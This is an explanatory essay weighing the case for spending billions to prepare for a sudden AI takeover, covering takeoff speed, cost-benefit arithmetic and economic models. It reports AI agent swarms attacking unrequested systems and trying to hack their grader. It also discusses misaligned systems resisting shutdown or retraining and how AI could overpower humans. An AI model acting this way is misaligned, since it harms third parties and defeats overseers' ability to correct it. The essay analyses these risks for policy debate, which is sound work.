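# Should billions be spent preparing for a sudden AI takeover? The case for and against

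## What the proposal is and what it assumes

In an AI takeover, artificial intelligence systems gain lasting control over the world's main decisions and resources against the will of humans, whether or not humans survive. Some researchers, economists and heads of AI companies see this as a real possibility within the next few decades. Some of them think the decisive stage could take only days or months, too little time for governments to organise a defence once it had begun. If they are right, the defence has to be paid for and built in advance. The question is whether a government or a large foundation should spend 10 billion dollars now to guard against a takeover that might come with little warning.

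The money would pay for preparation, meaning anything intended to lower the chance or the harm of a takeover: research on making AI systems safe, tests of what they can do, oversight, computer security, stronger defences across society, and slower development. The main loss from slower development would be that people get the benefits of better AI later, which is not a government expense.

Most of the worry starts from misalignment, an AI system's pursuit of goals that its makers did not intend. Joseph Carlsmith (2021) distinguishes this from an ordinary technical failure in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a long report written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but does not work against the people cleaning it, whereas a capable planner with unwanted goals might work against the people trying to stop it. The danger also does not require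 a single dominant machine. Carlsmith points out that humans hold power over chimpanzees even though no one person or institution rules the world.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. People who fear an AI takeover usually consider it an existential risk, but this does not follow automatically. Carlsmith treats the claim that losing power to machines would be a catastrophe as a separate premise.

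Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A takeoff is fast, or sudden, if it takes hours to months, and slow if it takes years or decades. Writers draw these lines in different places. The philosopher Nick Bostrom reserves "fast" for minutes, hours or days and calls a takeoff of months or years "moderate", as David Thorstad, also a philosopher, notes in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. Speed is also only one of the things people have in mind when they talk about a dramatic takeoff. Carlsmith separates five:

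- fast progress;
- discontinuous progress, much faster than past trends would have predicted;
- concentrated progress, which leaves one group far ahead of everyone else;
- an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI systems and growth accelerates;
- recursive self-improvement, in which one particular system keeps improving itself.

A sudden takeoff need not be local, since it could be over in a month and still leave several companies level with one another. In the exchanges collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky use "foom" to mean a takeoff that is both sudden and local, in which one small project outgrows the rest of the world combined.

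### The chain of premises

The argument for spending the 10 billion dollars has six premises.

1. AI ability could rise very fast.
2. A system that pulled ahead could overpower everyone else.
3. It might try to.
4. Nobody could respond adequately once it had begun.
5. Money spent beforehand lowers the risk.
6. Nothing else does more good per dollar.

Premises 1 to 4 describe a danger, while premises 5 and 6 concern spending money to prepare for it. A person can believe in the danger and still oppose the spending. Carlsmith's argument, which also has six premises, covers only the danger. It leaves aside what anyone could do to lower the risk and how that work would compare with work on other issues.

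None of the six premises is secure. Thorstad objects to premise 1 because it posits extraordinary growth and its defenders have not produced evidence to match. Premise 3 usually rests on the instrumental convergence thesis, roughly that a capable planner has reason to gain power whatever its final goal, because power helps with most goals. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) examines the leading defences of that thesis and concludes that none establishes it in a form strong enough to support the fear of disempowerment. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, supports premise 4. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he likens political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's sentient tree, who needs a full day to say hello to another tree.

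Suddenness matters most to premises 1, 2 and 4. It is the claim made in premise 1, and premise 2 relies heavily on it, because a small project could hardly overpower the world if the world had years to copy its methods or arm itself. Bostrom calls the winning position a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. In the discussion under KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group post on Bostrom's book, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that very fast change could produce such an advantage, especially if it surprised most of the world. Without rapid change, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. He gave the example of a company with 0.01% of the world's resources that ends up with 90% because the capacity to do AI research abruptly becomes what counts. He thought the same shift in value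 would not matter much if it happened slowly.

Premise 4 depends on whether outsiders notice the takeoff in time, not on exactly how many weeks it lasts. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that his argument would still hold if the foom took two years instead of one week. Hanson answered that if the AI was visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secure for two years is difficult but hardly unheard of. A takeoff much longer than "hours to months" could therefore, if kept secret, leave people as helpless as a fast public one.

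Speed affects the other premises less directly. How quickly an AI system became capable does not determine what it would try to do. But a fast takeoff leaves less time between the first "warning shots", Carlsmith's term for visible misbehaviour by systems still weak enough to correct, and the arrival of systems that nobody can correct. People would have less evidence about premise 3 when they most needed it. Speed also makes premise 5 urgent, because in a slow takeoff, money spent later could achieve much of the same result, with better knowledge of the systems.

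A second argument for spending does not depend on a takeover being sudden. Carlsmith thinks serious risk can arise without any of the five kinds of dramatic takeoff. He assumed none of them when he roughly estimated a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070, which he later raised to above 10%. If most of the capable systems seek power in unintended ways, and such systems drive most of science and the economy, humans are in a weak position even if the change was gradual. The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, treats the danger as a one-time risk that arrives after about five to twenty years, and his model does not include the speed of takeoff. In most of the cases he considers, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is worthwhile even if only people now alive count. For the United States that is close to 300 billion dollars a year, about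 thirty times the 10-billion-dollar programme. However, the risk he models is broader than takeover, since it includes people using AI to make weapons such as engineered viruses.

### The arithmetic

Supporters and critics can put their disagreement into one formula. The expected benefit of the programme is the chance of each step in the danger, multiplied together, times the fraction of the risk that the money removes, times the loss if the takeover happens:

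B = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × r × L

Here p₁ to p₄ are the chances that premises 1 to 4 hold, each assuming that the earlier premises hold, r is the fraction of the risk removed, and L is the loss in dollars. For example, p₂ is the chance that a system could overpower everyone if it has already pulled ahead rapidly, which may be far higher than the chance that any AI system ever could. If B is larger than the cost C, the programme is worth its cost. Premise 6 is stricter, because it requires B divided by C to be at least as large as the same ratio for the best other use of the money.

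To take an example with invented numbers, suppose the four chances are 0.2, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.5. Multiplied together, they give a 1% chance of takeover by this route. Suppose also that spending 10 billion dollars would remove a thousandth of that risk, so that the chance of takeover falls by one in 100,000. Finally, suppose a takeover would kill 100 million people, and price each death at 10 million dollars. That is about the value of a statistical life in the United States, which government agencies use to price small reductions in the risk of death. The loss from a takeover is then 1,000 trillion dollars, and the expected benefit of the spending is 10 billion dollars, the same as its cost. One in 100,000 is therefore the break-even risk reduction here, meaning the smallest fall in the probability of catastrophe that would make the spending worth its cost.

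If each of the four chances is set at 0.1, which sounds only a little more sceptical, the chance of takeover drops to one in 10,000 and the benefit to 100 million dollars, a hundredth of the price. If the original chances are kept but the takeover kills all 8 billion people alive, with each death valued as before, the benefit is 800 billion dollars. Changes that a reasonable person might make therefore move the answer by a factor of eighty or a hundred in either direction, and there is no record of past takeovers from which to estimate r. Jones, who has a similar term for the effectiveness of spending, finds that spending is not worthwhile mainly when the risk is low and the way of reducing it is ineffective.

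The second argument fits the same scheme. A takeover that follows a slow takeoff has its own probabilities, and probably its own r, so the expected benefit of preparing for it is a separate product that is added to the first. Someone who sets p₁ near zero has therefore dismissed only the first product.

### How the dispute arose

The idea of a runaway goes back at least to the mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity, including designing machines, so that it could design even better ones. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought the first such machine would be the last invention humans need make, provided it was docile enough to explain how to keep it under control. He doesn't say in this passage how fast the explosion would be, and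 he treats it as certain, which later writers have not.

In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued for weeks, on the blog they then shared, about how fast an AI could gain power. Hanson summarised Yudkowsky's claim as being that a single AI would grow within roughly a week from unimportant to strong enough to take over the world. He thought this was far outside what growth economists or most AI researchers would expect. Yudkowsky objected that he had in mind some years of work to reach a critical point, followed by a burst of growth. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) restated the question as one about returns, asking whether the gains from an AI system improving itself would dwindle, keep pace with ordinary economic growth, or keep accelerating.

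The two men disagreed less about the value of the work than their reputation suggests. Hanson approved of somebody planning for a foom even if the chance was small. He objected that if enough people overestimated the chance, the subject would draw too much attention away from other important futures, and he asked whether the thinking could wait until the problem appeared. At the time, the dispute was over the attention of a few people and very little money.

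Bostrom gave the fear a fuller philosophical defence in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely and that one project might gain a decisive strategic advantage from it. Thorstad, a critic of the idea, thinks it influenced donors through effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct giving to wherever it does the most good. He credits the idea with helping to move philanthropic money from global health and development towards preventing existential catastrophe.

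The argument reached the general public in the autumn of 2026. Franzen (2026) describes the events in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*. On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that Anthropic and OpenAI, his former employer, were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade above 10%. News came on 12 September that Amodei himself wanted the industry to slow down, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development*.

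Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI platform Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm, similarly misaligned, could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He set no date for a takeover of the world, which would go much further. He also partly agreed with the people who had wanted to wait, writing that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers.

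Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman backed a slowdown, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic CEO warns AI botnet swarms could soon take over the internet* (2026). President Trump dismissed the warnings. Franzen, a technology journalist, agreed with Trump about extinction, though he worries a good deal about humans using AI against other humans. Other critics suspected that the warnings were a sales pitch or an attempt to get regulators to shut out smaller competitors. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), the essayist Scott Alexander replied that Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed, and that researchers with no company to promote share the concern. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, 72% wanted safety research to have more priority. This is a good reply to the charge about motives, but it does not affect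 the six premises, and wanting more priority for safety research does not mean endorsing any particular sum.

There are four positions on how to use the 10 billion dollars. Some people would spend it now to prepare for a sudden takeover, because there would be no time to prepare once it started. Others would prepare whatever the speed, because they think the stakes justify the cost even if AI advances gradually. A third group would wait, because they expect the work to be cheaper and better targeted once the dangerous systems, or at least similar ones, exist to be studied. A fourth group would spend the money on other problems, either because they think it would do more good there or because they doubt that anyone knows how to use billions of dollars to make AI safer.

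## The case for preparing before a sudden takeover

People who would spend the 10 billion dollars now argue that societies usually deal with danger after it has caused harm, and that a takeover completed within weeks would leave no time to respond that way. Courts hear a case once somebody has been hurt, insurers raise premiums once claims come in, and legislatures tend to act after a disaster. This has worked tolerably well for cars, drugs and aircraft because each accident left most of the world intact and able to write a better rule.

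### No time to react

Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that what people can still do depends on the speed of the takeoff. If it lasts days, he thought, the outcome depends on preparations people have already made, and they might notice nothing unusual before they had lost. If it lasts months, they can use existing institutions and security systems but cannot design new ones in time.

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky uses the game of Go to illustrate how fast a machine can improve. AlphaZero surpassed all accumulated human knowledge of the game after about a day of playing against itself. Go is a favourable case because a computer can simulate millions of games overnight and determine with certainty who won each one. Few of the skills needed to overpower a government can be practised in a simulator that fast and accurate.

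Other people make the argument on a scale of months or years. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that automated AI research might speed progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They added that the world has no technical or governance tools for deliberately slowing the whole field. If they are right, even governments that agreed to slow it would have no tools ready to do so. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the economists Growiec and Prettner (2026) complain that regulation comes late and still deals mostly with privacy and intellectual property.

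Amodei's September essay gives the most specific warning, that a more capable swarm might build a botnet within 6 to 12 months, between March and September 2027. He does not say how likely such a swarm is. In the Hugging Face incident, Amodei writes, the agents sacrificed themselves for the success of the group and tried to hack the "grader" that evaluated them, though they did little damage. He thinks later swarms could do more and more damage if AI became more powerful without the necessary guardrails.

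If such a botnet did 200 billion dollars of damage, the loss would be one five-thousandth of the 1,000 trillion dollars that a takeover costs in the worked example. To pay for itself on the botnet alone, the 10-billion-dollar programme would have to cut the chance of one by five percentage points, which would be hard to achieve with new spending within a year.

Governments can also act faster than the argument implies. Many closed schools and borders within days in March 2020, because they already had emergency powers and broadly agreed that there was an emergency. If a takeoff lasts months, some of the most useful preparation may be to give governments legal authority to shut down data centres and to train people to use it. That would cost far less than 10 billion dollars, though a shutdown would probably come too late if the takeoff lasted only days.

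### No second try

Yudkowsky's central claim in *AGI Ruin* is that alignment, the work of making an AI system's goals match what people want, has to succeed on the first really dangerous try because failure on that try is fatal. Growiec and Prettner give the usual explanation, which is that once an AI system controls critical decisions, it will not let anyone switch it off or reprogram it, because either would stop it from reaching its goals.

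In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares compare the task to the hardest space missions and consider it harder. Adler explains the comparison in a review of the book. Before a craft enters the Martian atmosphere, its engineers have tested it only in approximations of the conditions there.

The essay *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) describes two spacecraft failures. NASA's engineers built the Viking 1 lander so that they could repair its software by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect its battery, but the update overwrote the program that pointed the antenna, so they could not send a correction. The fear about AI is similar. Operators may plan to retrain a system if it misbehaves, but the misbehaviour could itself prevent the retraining. In the second failure,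 NASA lost contact with Mars Observer, launched in 1992, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked past a valve and built up over eleven months in zero gravity, conditions that no test on Earth could fully reproduce.

*Irretrievability* argues that people may not get many chances to learn even if AI improves step by step, and gives the fall of France as an example. The French began the Maginot Line in 1929 and expected any attack through the Ardennes forest to take at least three days, more probably a week, which would give them time to move troops. The German army got through faster than that, and although it crossed the border gradually, one battalion after another, France had no chance to rebuild its defences in the right place. Similarly, a shoe company can redesign a shoe many times but has only one chance to survive as a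 start-up.

The logic seems sound, and it applies to slow takeoffs as well as fast ones. The examples are weaker evidence because they come from a list of failures. Viking 1 had worked on Mars for six years before the fatal update. Humanity may also be able to avoid having a single try, an option space engineers do not have. It faces a single try only if some AI system, or some group of systems acting together, could take over if it tried. If defences stay strong enough to prevent that, a rebellious system may do serious damage, but people can try again. This is a reason to spend part of the money on defences and not only on alignment.

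### Research that money cannot hurry

Some work has to be done in order. If a team needs the result of one experiment to design the next, hiring ten more teams will not make the last experiment happen much sooner. Mars Observer took almost eight years from approval to launch, even though the physics was well understood. A government that committed 10 billion dollars in the final months could pay for many projects at once, but there would be time for very little work that has to be done in sequence.

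In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2017) borrows an analogy from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. If astronomers saw an alien fleet that would land in thirty years, people would start thinking about it today. Yudkowsky says that anyone who claimed nothing useful could be done yet should have a schedule showing what to start when, and that without one they are just procrastinating.

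Nobody knows how long the sequence is. Amodei believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time for alignment. His plan for gaining that time has three steps, none of which depends mainly on money. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic has promised to do this regardless of what other companies decide. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

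Lifland (2026) writes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that slowing down for a year or two is not nearly enough. He and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, say that making the risk very low would take many years of slowdown.

AI itself may shorten the sequence. According to Growiec and Prettner, the industry's main plan is to have each generation of automated researchers help train and supervise the next. If that works, a decade of alignment research might take only a few months. Yudkowsky, who wrote *AGI Ruin*, made a similar point about tools in 2017, when he estimated that one graduate student could do in a week anything the whole field could do with neural networks about five years earlier. This is a reason against funding large numbers of experiments now.

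*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, warns that a century of technological progress could happen within a few years, and that people cannot always leave the resulting problems to future AI systems. Hardening a power grid or negotiating inspections with China will probably stay slow even if research speeds up, so the case for starting early is stronger for such work than for research that AI may soon do cheaply.

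### Who bears the loss

An AI company that causes a catastrophe can lose at most its own value. Suppose a company worth $2 trillion can lower the chance of takeover by one in 100,000. In the worked example, that reduction is worth $10 billion to the world but only $20 million to the shareholders as investors. They would also lose their own lives or freedom in a takeover, as would everyone else, but the company's accounts don't include those losses. A company that looked only at its accounts would spend a five-hundredth of what the reduction is worth to the world.

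Competition strengthens the case for preparing. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that more than $7 trillion will go into scaling AI over five years. Anthropic and OpenAI are preparing to go public at valuations in the trillions, and they face pressure to justify those valuations with better models. Growiec and Prettner describe a race in which nobody can credibly coordinate on the best outcome, and they call the current underinvestment in safety alarming.

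This is the standard economic argument for public money, and it needs no assumption about speed, but it doesn't settle who should pay. A tax on developers or a legal duty to spend on safety might achieve the same result without a 10-billion-dollar public programme. Liability for damages would work less well here than elsewhere, because after a takeover there would be no court to enforce it.

### No clear warning

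Yudkowsky argues that the many people who would accept all this but prefer to wait for a sign will never get one that is clear enough. He first cites a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley had students fill in a questionnaire while smoke poured into the room. Five of the eight groups of three did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. In later versions, students responded 75% of the time when alone and 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who feigned apathy. He interprets this to mean that people fear looking foolish more than they doubt the fire. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but it works because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave.

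Yudkowsky argues that the warning signs for AI will only ever be ambiguous. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and flew two years later. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and produced one in 1942. If the people who made these breakthroughs could not see them coming, outsiders had even less chance. At a conference, Yudkowsky asked a panel of prominent AI researchers, most of whom thought human-level AI was far off, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers.

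Yudkowsky's anecdotes are good, but he picked them because the forecasters were wrong, and he doesn't count the times experts saw a technology coming. The essay's predictions have had a mixed record since 2017. He expected the heads of major AI groups to keep mocking the fear of extinction until the end, but Amodei and Altman have asked for a slowdown. He was right that people would argue about the warning signs. Amodei concedes that the Hugging Face incident is easy to dismiss because no one was hurt, and President Trump has dismissed the warnings.

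A reader commenting under the essay noted that people obey fire alarms partly because schools drill them to, and suggested that a government could likewise choose a somewhat arbitrary advance in AI as its trigger and rehearse the response. The reader doubted that this was worth doing because the work should already have begun. But the suggestion is a better reply to Yudkowsky than the reader thought, because a trigger fixed by law does not require everyone to agree about the danger when the time comes.

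### How much of the case needs a sudden takeoff

| Reason | Takeoff of days | Takeoff of months | Takeoff of a few years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No time to react | Holds | Holds for new laws and institutions, less for existing powers | Weak |
| No second try | Holds | Holds | Holds, though people get more practice first |
| Research takes years in sequence | Holds | Holds | Holds only for the longest work |
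| Developers underspend | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| No clear warning | Holds | Holds | Doubtful, because more signs appear but people may still dispute them |

Of the five reasons to prepare, only the lack of time to react requires a takeoff of months or less, so people who doubt that AI will take off suddenly can still have reasons to support the spending. But the two reasons that hold at every speed, the lack of a second try and the underspending, are reasons to spend at some point before the danger arrives, not necessarily now. The case for spending now depends on the other three, which weaken as the takeoff lengthens.

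Speed also matters to the argument in Yudkowsky and Soares's book. *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, a review by someone who once worked with them, sets out one version of it: if anyone built a superintelligence with current techniques in a world like today's, everyone would die; the world will still be like today's when somebody builds one; so everyone will die. A very fast takeoff would make the second premise true. In a slow one, weaker AI systems would have had years to change the world, including its defences. The reviewer does not think Yudkowsky and Soares mean to rely on that premise, since they take no position on when superintelligence will arrive. Without it, they need another reason to think that defences built with the help of weaker AI would fail.

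### Research budgets or a halt

Yudkowsky and Soares accept the danger in its most extreme form and do not think a research budget will avert it. According to *More Was Possible*, Asterisk's review of their book, they argue that whatever values developers try to give a superintelligence, the takeoff will warp them beyond recognition, so the only hope is not to build one. Yudkowsky was already pessimistic in April 2022, when he said that "humanity isn't going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard" (quoted in Kraus, 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*).

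In the formula for the programme's benefit, this means setting r, the fraction of the risk that the money removes, close to zero for research, so the size of the loss hardly matters. Some people who are most afraid of a takeover would therefore see little value in 10 billion dollars of alignment research, though they might welcome the same sum if it helped governments agree on a halt and enforce it.

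Alexander encountered this attitude as a grant-maker. In his *Book Review* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he recalls asking the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation, why he should fund it instead of groups with better-known supporters. The institute answered "moral clarity". Alexander says that most people in AI safety, including himself, are uncertain and confused.

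There are many positions in between. Lifland wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate an international slowdown with China. If the talks failed, he would have companies resume as slowly as they could without losing to China. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström compares Amodei's original proposal to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50. He argues that the only sensible thing is to stop the car. Amodei rejects a stop as infeasible and undesirable, and repeated this view in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

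People who favour stopping also disagree about who should stop first. Alexander supports a global pause but criticises campaigners who put most of their effort into getting companies to stop unilaterally and raise awareness. In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Zvi (2026) answers that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to carry on. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposes a conditional unilateral pause, in which one company stops training more capable models, moves the staff to alignment and product work, and resumes if no other company follows. The company would be paying for more alignment research during the pause.

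The underlying disagreement is about how much researchers can learn from today's systems. Amodei calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", but compares studying the alignment of 2023 models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. *Irretrievability* cites Mars Observer, which was different enough from earlier probes to fail even though NASA had learned a great deal from them. If Amodei is right, research money and a year or two of delay complement each other. If lessons from weak systems do not carry over to strong ones, the same money buys a design that almost works. No experiment on today's models can fully settle the disagreement, because it concerns systems that do not exist yet.

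A 10-billion-dollar programme can start before anyone chooses between Amodei's plan and a halt, because both require a way to check that a rival has really slowed down. *Pacing the Frontier* asked the American government to support work on such checks.

### Whether the warnings serve the companies

People who suspect that the warnings are a sales pitch assume that a machine clever enough to kill everyone must be clever enough for office work. Alexander thinks the most popular charge is that the warnings are meant to shut out smaller competitors. He also mentions a third, that talk of extinction distracts the public from present harms such as plagiarism and water use.

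Alexander's reply relies heavily on people who had nothing to gain. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about the technology he had helped to invent. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with him, began campaigning the same year and did not belong to any major AI company. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Yann LeCun, the third winner of that award, is not worried, and he runs an AI company worth $3 billion. Alexander adds that Amodei's interest in coordination dates back to at least 2017, when, as an OpenAI employee, he hired an adviser who proposed a coalition of laboratories to avert an arms race.

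This rebuts the claim that the companies invented the fear, but not the stronger objection, which accepts that they are sincere. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, believes that concern about safety motivates Amodei, but argues that a slowdown would also benefit the leading laboratories. Their models have improved so quickly that several business problems have built up, and slower progress would give the companies time to catch up. For example, he had expected Anthropic and OpenAI to earn high profits by tying their models closely to the software that runs them. He is now less sure of that, and Microsoft now runs models from several developers in its own software.

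Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raises the conflict of interest from the other side. Karpf notes that Amodei was worried enough to call for a slowdown but not enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares. Karpf also rejects Amodei's comparison between outside evaluators and the supervisors who sit inside banks, arguing that banks listen to supervisors because the government can punish them.

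A convenient warning can still be true, so none of this lowers the probability of a takeover, but it does affect who should control the money. Companies that would gain from a particular kind of slowdown should not design it or choose who inspects them. Mills reports distrust of some existing evaluators because they have close ties to the industry and draw on the same pool of investors and funders. A public programme could pay inspectors with money the companies do not control, and a legislature could give them the power to impose penalties.

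## The cost-benefit case, which does not need the takeover to be sudden

Ten billion dollars is about 29 dollars for each of the 340 million people in the United States. Whether the programme is worth the money to them depends on how much it lowers their risk of dying in a takeover. The speed of the takeover hardly matters, since a person who dies at the end of a slow takeover loses nearly as much as one who dies in a sudden one. Several economists who argue for large safety budgets reason this way, and their models leave out takeoff speed.

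### The price of a small risk

The value of a statistical life, 10 million dollars in the earlier worked example, comes from what people will pay to avoid small risks. If each of 10,000 people would pay 1,000 dollars to escape a one-in-10,000 risk of dying, between them they would pay 10 million dollars to prevent one death on average. American agencies work the figure out mainly from wages, by measuring how much more employers pay for dangerous jobs. The Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was 11.8 million dollars, within a range of about 7 to 16.5 million, according to Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*

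At 10 million dollars each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth 3,400 trillion dollars. Dividing the programme's cost by that sum gives a break-even risk reduction of about 3 in a million. If the chance of a takeover that kills everyone is 1%, the programme has to remove about 0.03% of that risk to break even, and if the chance is 0.1%, it has to remove 0.3%. The break-even figure in the earlier worked example was higher, at one in 100,000, because that takeover killed only 100 million people.

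This calculation is cautious in one way, because it ignores people outside the United States and those not yet born. It also ignores every loss except death. In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, the economist Danial Lashkari asks about catastrophes that leave people alive, such as mass unemployment or a concentration of political power. A takeover that left humans alive but powerless would be another, and the value of a statistical life cannot be used to price it.

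### Consumption or safety

Jones asks how much a whole country should spend, which is harder than asking whether one programme pays. He imagines an average person with a fixed income who faces a single deadly risk at the end of a period of about ten years. The person can consume the income or spend part of it on lowering the risk. Consumption is pleasant now, while safety raises the chance of being alive to consume later. The best choice is to keep moving money into safety until the last dollar does as much good there as it would in consumption:

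u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV

On the left is the satisfaction from one more dollar of consumption, c. On the right is the fall in the risk δ from one more dollar of safety spending, x, multiplied by the value of the rest of the person's life, V, which β discounts because it lies in the future. Rearranging gives a condition for s, the share of income that goes to safety:

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

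Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is measured in years of consumption. Americans consume about 56,000 dollars a year each, so a life worth 10 million dollars is worth about 180 years of consumption. Jones takes 1% as a reasonable benchmark for the risk over two decades. He uses 0.01 for effectiveness, so raising spending by 1% would lower a 1% risk to 0.9999%. Multiplying effectiveness, risk and the value of life gives 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, and he concludes that spending at least 1.8% of GDP could be worthwhile.

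Jones got the idea from Covid-19. The pandemic had a mortality rate of about 0.3%, and the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP as people stayed at home and businesses closed. He argues that if Americans accepted that loss to limit a 0.3% risk, they should be willing to pay a comparable amount to reduce an AI risk that many experts think is at least as large. He does not claim that 4% was the right amount. In earlier work with Robert Hall and Peter Klenow, he found that people should have been willing to give up 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic, assuming a mortality rate of 0.44%.

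The Covid comparison supports a value of 10 million dollars per life less strongly than it seems to. Four per cent of today's GDP is about 3,400 dollars per person. If that sacrifice had prevented deaths equal to 0.3% of the population, Americans would have paid about 1.1 million dollars for each life saved. Nobody knows how many deaths the lost output prevented, and people might have paid more if they had needed to.

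The full model replaces the single effectiveness figure with a curve. At the baseline, the risk is 1% without any spending, and no amount of money can remove more than half of it. One year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, a second year's GDP half of what was left, and so on:

risk = 0.5% + 0.5% × (1/2)^X

where X is total spending, measured in years of GDP. The best budget then comes out at 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which leaves a risk of 0.67%. Jones also changes the assumptions one at a time.

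| Assumption changed from the baseline | Best spending, % of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2 |
| Money can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable part | 7.2 |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable part | 12.5 |
| Life worth 5 million dollars | 8.3 |
| Danger 5 years away | 16.9 |
| Danger 20 years away | 10.2 |
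| One future generation counts as well | 29.5 |

Better tools can call for a smaller budget. If spending a year's GDP would remove 80% of the removable risk rather than 50%, the budget is lower, because less money is needed to remove most of that risk.

To allow for uncertainty about all the assumptions at once, Jones ran 10 million simulations, drawing the risk evenly from between 0 and 2% and the other main inputs from similarly wide ranges. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%. When he raised the upper limit on the risk to 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the share of runs with a best budget of zero fell to 12.8%. The baseline result appeared in Jones's January 2025 draft, and he presented the same simulation results in slides that August. He still concludes in the abstract of the published chapter that at least 1% of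 GDP a year is justified in most cases.

The effectiveness figures are Jones's assumptions, not measurements. He treated every value in his range as equally likely, which matters a good deal because it leaves only about one chance in ten that spending a whole year's GDP would remove less than a tenth of the removable risk. Someone who doubts that anyone knows how to buy safety would put that chance far higher, and would find that the best amount to spend is zero much more often than a third of the time.

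### When the best budget is zero

Jones derives a simple test for whether to spend anything. He multiplies the effectiveness of spending a year's GDP by the number of years of spending and by people's willingness to pay to eliminate the removable risk. If the product is below 1, even the first dollar is better spent on consumption. In the baseline, the risk is 1%, half of it is removable, and a life is worth about 120 years of consumption after allowing for age and discounting, so willingness to pay is 60% of a year's GDP. With an effectiveness of 0.5 and 10 years of spending, the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so spending is worthwhile. The product falls below 1 if the money is a fifth as effective (0.6) or if the risk is 0.1% instead of 1% (0.3).

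The recommended budgets, however, are hard to reconcile with the value of life that Jones starts from, 10 million dollars. In the baseline case, spending a year's GDP lowers each person's risk of death by a quarter of a percentage point. That reduction is worth 25,000 dollars per person but costs about 85,000. The ten-year budget of 15.8% of GDP a year costs about 134,000 dollars per person, for a reduction worth about 33,000.

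The most likely explanation is a units error. In the March 2025 draft, Jones counts ten years of the spending's effect but appears to count only one year of its cost, and the test in the August slides has the same form. If all ten years of cost are counted, the 3 becomes 0.3, and the best budget at the baseline is zero.

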